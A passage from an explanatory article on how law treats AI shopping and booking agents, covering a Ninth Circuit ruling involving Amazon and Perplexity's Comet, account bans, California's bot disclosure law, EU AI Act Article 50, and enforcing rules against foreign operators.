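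Wu would instead ask whom the agent is acting for. If a customer asks for batteries and the agent buys them, the operator would share the customer's permission to use the site, wherever its servers are. If the operator also used the customer's login to gather Amazon's prices for its own business, it would need its own permission.

That test fits people's intuitions about assistants better than one based on cables and servers. Its weakness is that a site receives page requests but not the user's instruction. Twenty requests for battery prices could be a comparison for one customer or the operator's market research. Wu expects sites to examine their logs and get the rest of the evidence from the operator during a lawsuit, which Amazon can afford but a restaurant can't. HaystackID, which sells services for handling legal evidence, notes that the records may be split between the user's device,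 the user's account and the operator's systems.

### What changes if the user is the visitor

Under the ruling, Amazon can act against its own customers more easily than against Perplexity. The judges pointed out that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms for users. It could suspend anyone who shops with the Assistant, but Wu notes that the court record contains no evidence that it has.

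Amazon has good reason not to close the accounts of customers who use Comet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer brings Amazon $100 in profit a year, and that Comet reduces this by $10 because its Assistant ignores advertisements. Closing the account would cost Amazon the remaining $90. If Amazon successfully sued Perplexity, it would regain the $10 for every such customer without losing any of them.

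The restaurant is in a similar position if a diner's browser agent books six tables. It can ban the diner, but under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning it has no computer-access claim against the agent's maker. The maker would suffer only if enough banned diners stopped using its product. The ban therefore punishes someone who may have asked for only one table, and the company that could fix the error has less reason to. The diner might have a claim against that company, but would have to prove what went wrong inside its systems.

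Users may face lawsuits as well as bans. Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring the same computer-access claims against its customers. The judges thought it unlikely that Congress wanted to make these customers criminals, and a customer with a valid account has a strong defence. That defence would be weaker if Amazon closed the account and the customer used another one to send an agent back, because withdrawal of permission is decisive under *Power Ventures*.

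Goldman doubts there is an easy answer, and the case doesn't provide one. He sees problems whether or not sites can legally refuse visitors. If terms of service can make ordinary browsing unlawful, people would have to check every site's rules before using their preferred software. But sites with no legal power to refuse a visitor would lose a defence against hostile traffic.

### Does any law make an agent declare itself?

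The Ninth Circuit didn't decide whether Comet had to identify itself. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, and a policy that took effect in March 2026 extends a similar requirement to its sellers' software, PPC Land reports. These are contracts, so they don't create a duty for every agent on every website. Disclosure laws in California and the EU come closer to a general rule, but both have a different purpose.

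California's bot disclosure law, Senate Bill 1001, took effect in July 2019. As enacted, it prohibits using a bot to interact with another person in California online while intending to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity. The ban applies only if the aim is also to deceive them about the content of the communication, either to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot avoids liability.

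The law's definition of a person includes companies, so Amazon could argue that Comet was misleading it. But the rest of the law fits this case poorly. A customer who sends an agent to buy batteries wants the batteries and pays for them, so nothing in the order is false. The law also defines a bot as an automated account whose actions are all, or nearly all, not the result of a person, which hardly describes a customer's normal Amazon account. An automated account that posts fake reviews to sell a product is much closer to what the law covers. The law mainly benefits shoppers and voters whom someone is trying to persuade.

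Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with "natural persons" (human beings) to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty does not protect Amazon or its server, because neither is a natural person.

Article 50 could still apply to part of an agent's visit. If the agent opens a chat with a human support worker, the worker should probably learn that it is an AI. It is less clear whether the article applies when the agent fills in a booking form that a waiter reads an hour later, because that interaction may not be direct.

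A separate part of Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect it. A website could in principle check for this mark in a review or in a witness statement like the false one that reached the Philadelphia police. But a short text typed into a form has little room for a mark, and a click on "buy" or a request for two seats has none.

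The two laws also place the duty on different parties. California's applies to whoever uses the bot, which could be the diner, while Article 50's duty to inform people applies to the provider, usually the company that supplies the agent. Neither law creates a general duty for an agent to declare itself to the websites it visits.

A law requiring agents to declare themselves would have to define "agent" carefully. Browsers already fill in forms, block advertisements and read pages aloud for blind users. Educated Guesswork warns that Amazon's argument could extend to such tools, since a site could prohibit ad blockers in its terms and then sue any browser maker that didn't announce one. A duty to declare every agent would also expose price-checking bots, a concern critics have raised about Web Bot Auth. A narrower duty, for example to declare agents that place orders or submit statements, would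 avoid much of this harm, but a witness who used an agent to submit a tip would still have to disclose the agent.

### Enforcing the rules across borders

Amazon at least knew whom to sue and where. Perplexity is based in San Francisco, has valuable assets there, and answered Amazon's complaint in court. If an unsigned agent visits from abroad, the site's owner may first have to find out who operates it. The owner must then find a court with authority over the operator, deliver the court papers, and win the case. A US judgment isn't automatically enforceable in another country, so a foreign court may have to approve it before the owner can collect any money.

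For most sites, pursuing an operator costs more than the harm the operator caused. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pursuing an operator costs $20,000 and has a 50% chance of success. If a restaurant can recover only its loss, the case is worthwhile only if it lost more than $40,000. The loss from six empty tables is far smaller, as is the loss from a typical case of scraping. The site could sue over many visits together, but it would have to show that the same operator was behind them.

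Regulators have more money than restaurants, but they face some of the same limits. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that put AI systems on the EU market, and breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (whichever is higher, for a large company). A company with European offices and customers has to take these fines seriously, but a small operator with neither may ignore them, particularly if it doesn't plan to do business there. Even large companies can withdraw a service from a country, as Google did with YouTube uploads and comments in South Korea.

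Authorities can sometimes reach a foreign operator through companies within their jurisdiction, such as its web host, payment processor or app store. Chesney's injunction would have used this approach for data by requiring Perplexity to destroy copies held by outside hosts and other service providers. But hosts can't easily tell a forbidden booking from a permitted one, and an operator can move to a host in another country. When the agent runs in a user's browser, there may be no host handling its visits.

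The restaurant can avoid most of these problems by taking a deposit when the agent books, since it then has little left to collect abroad.
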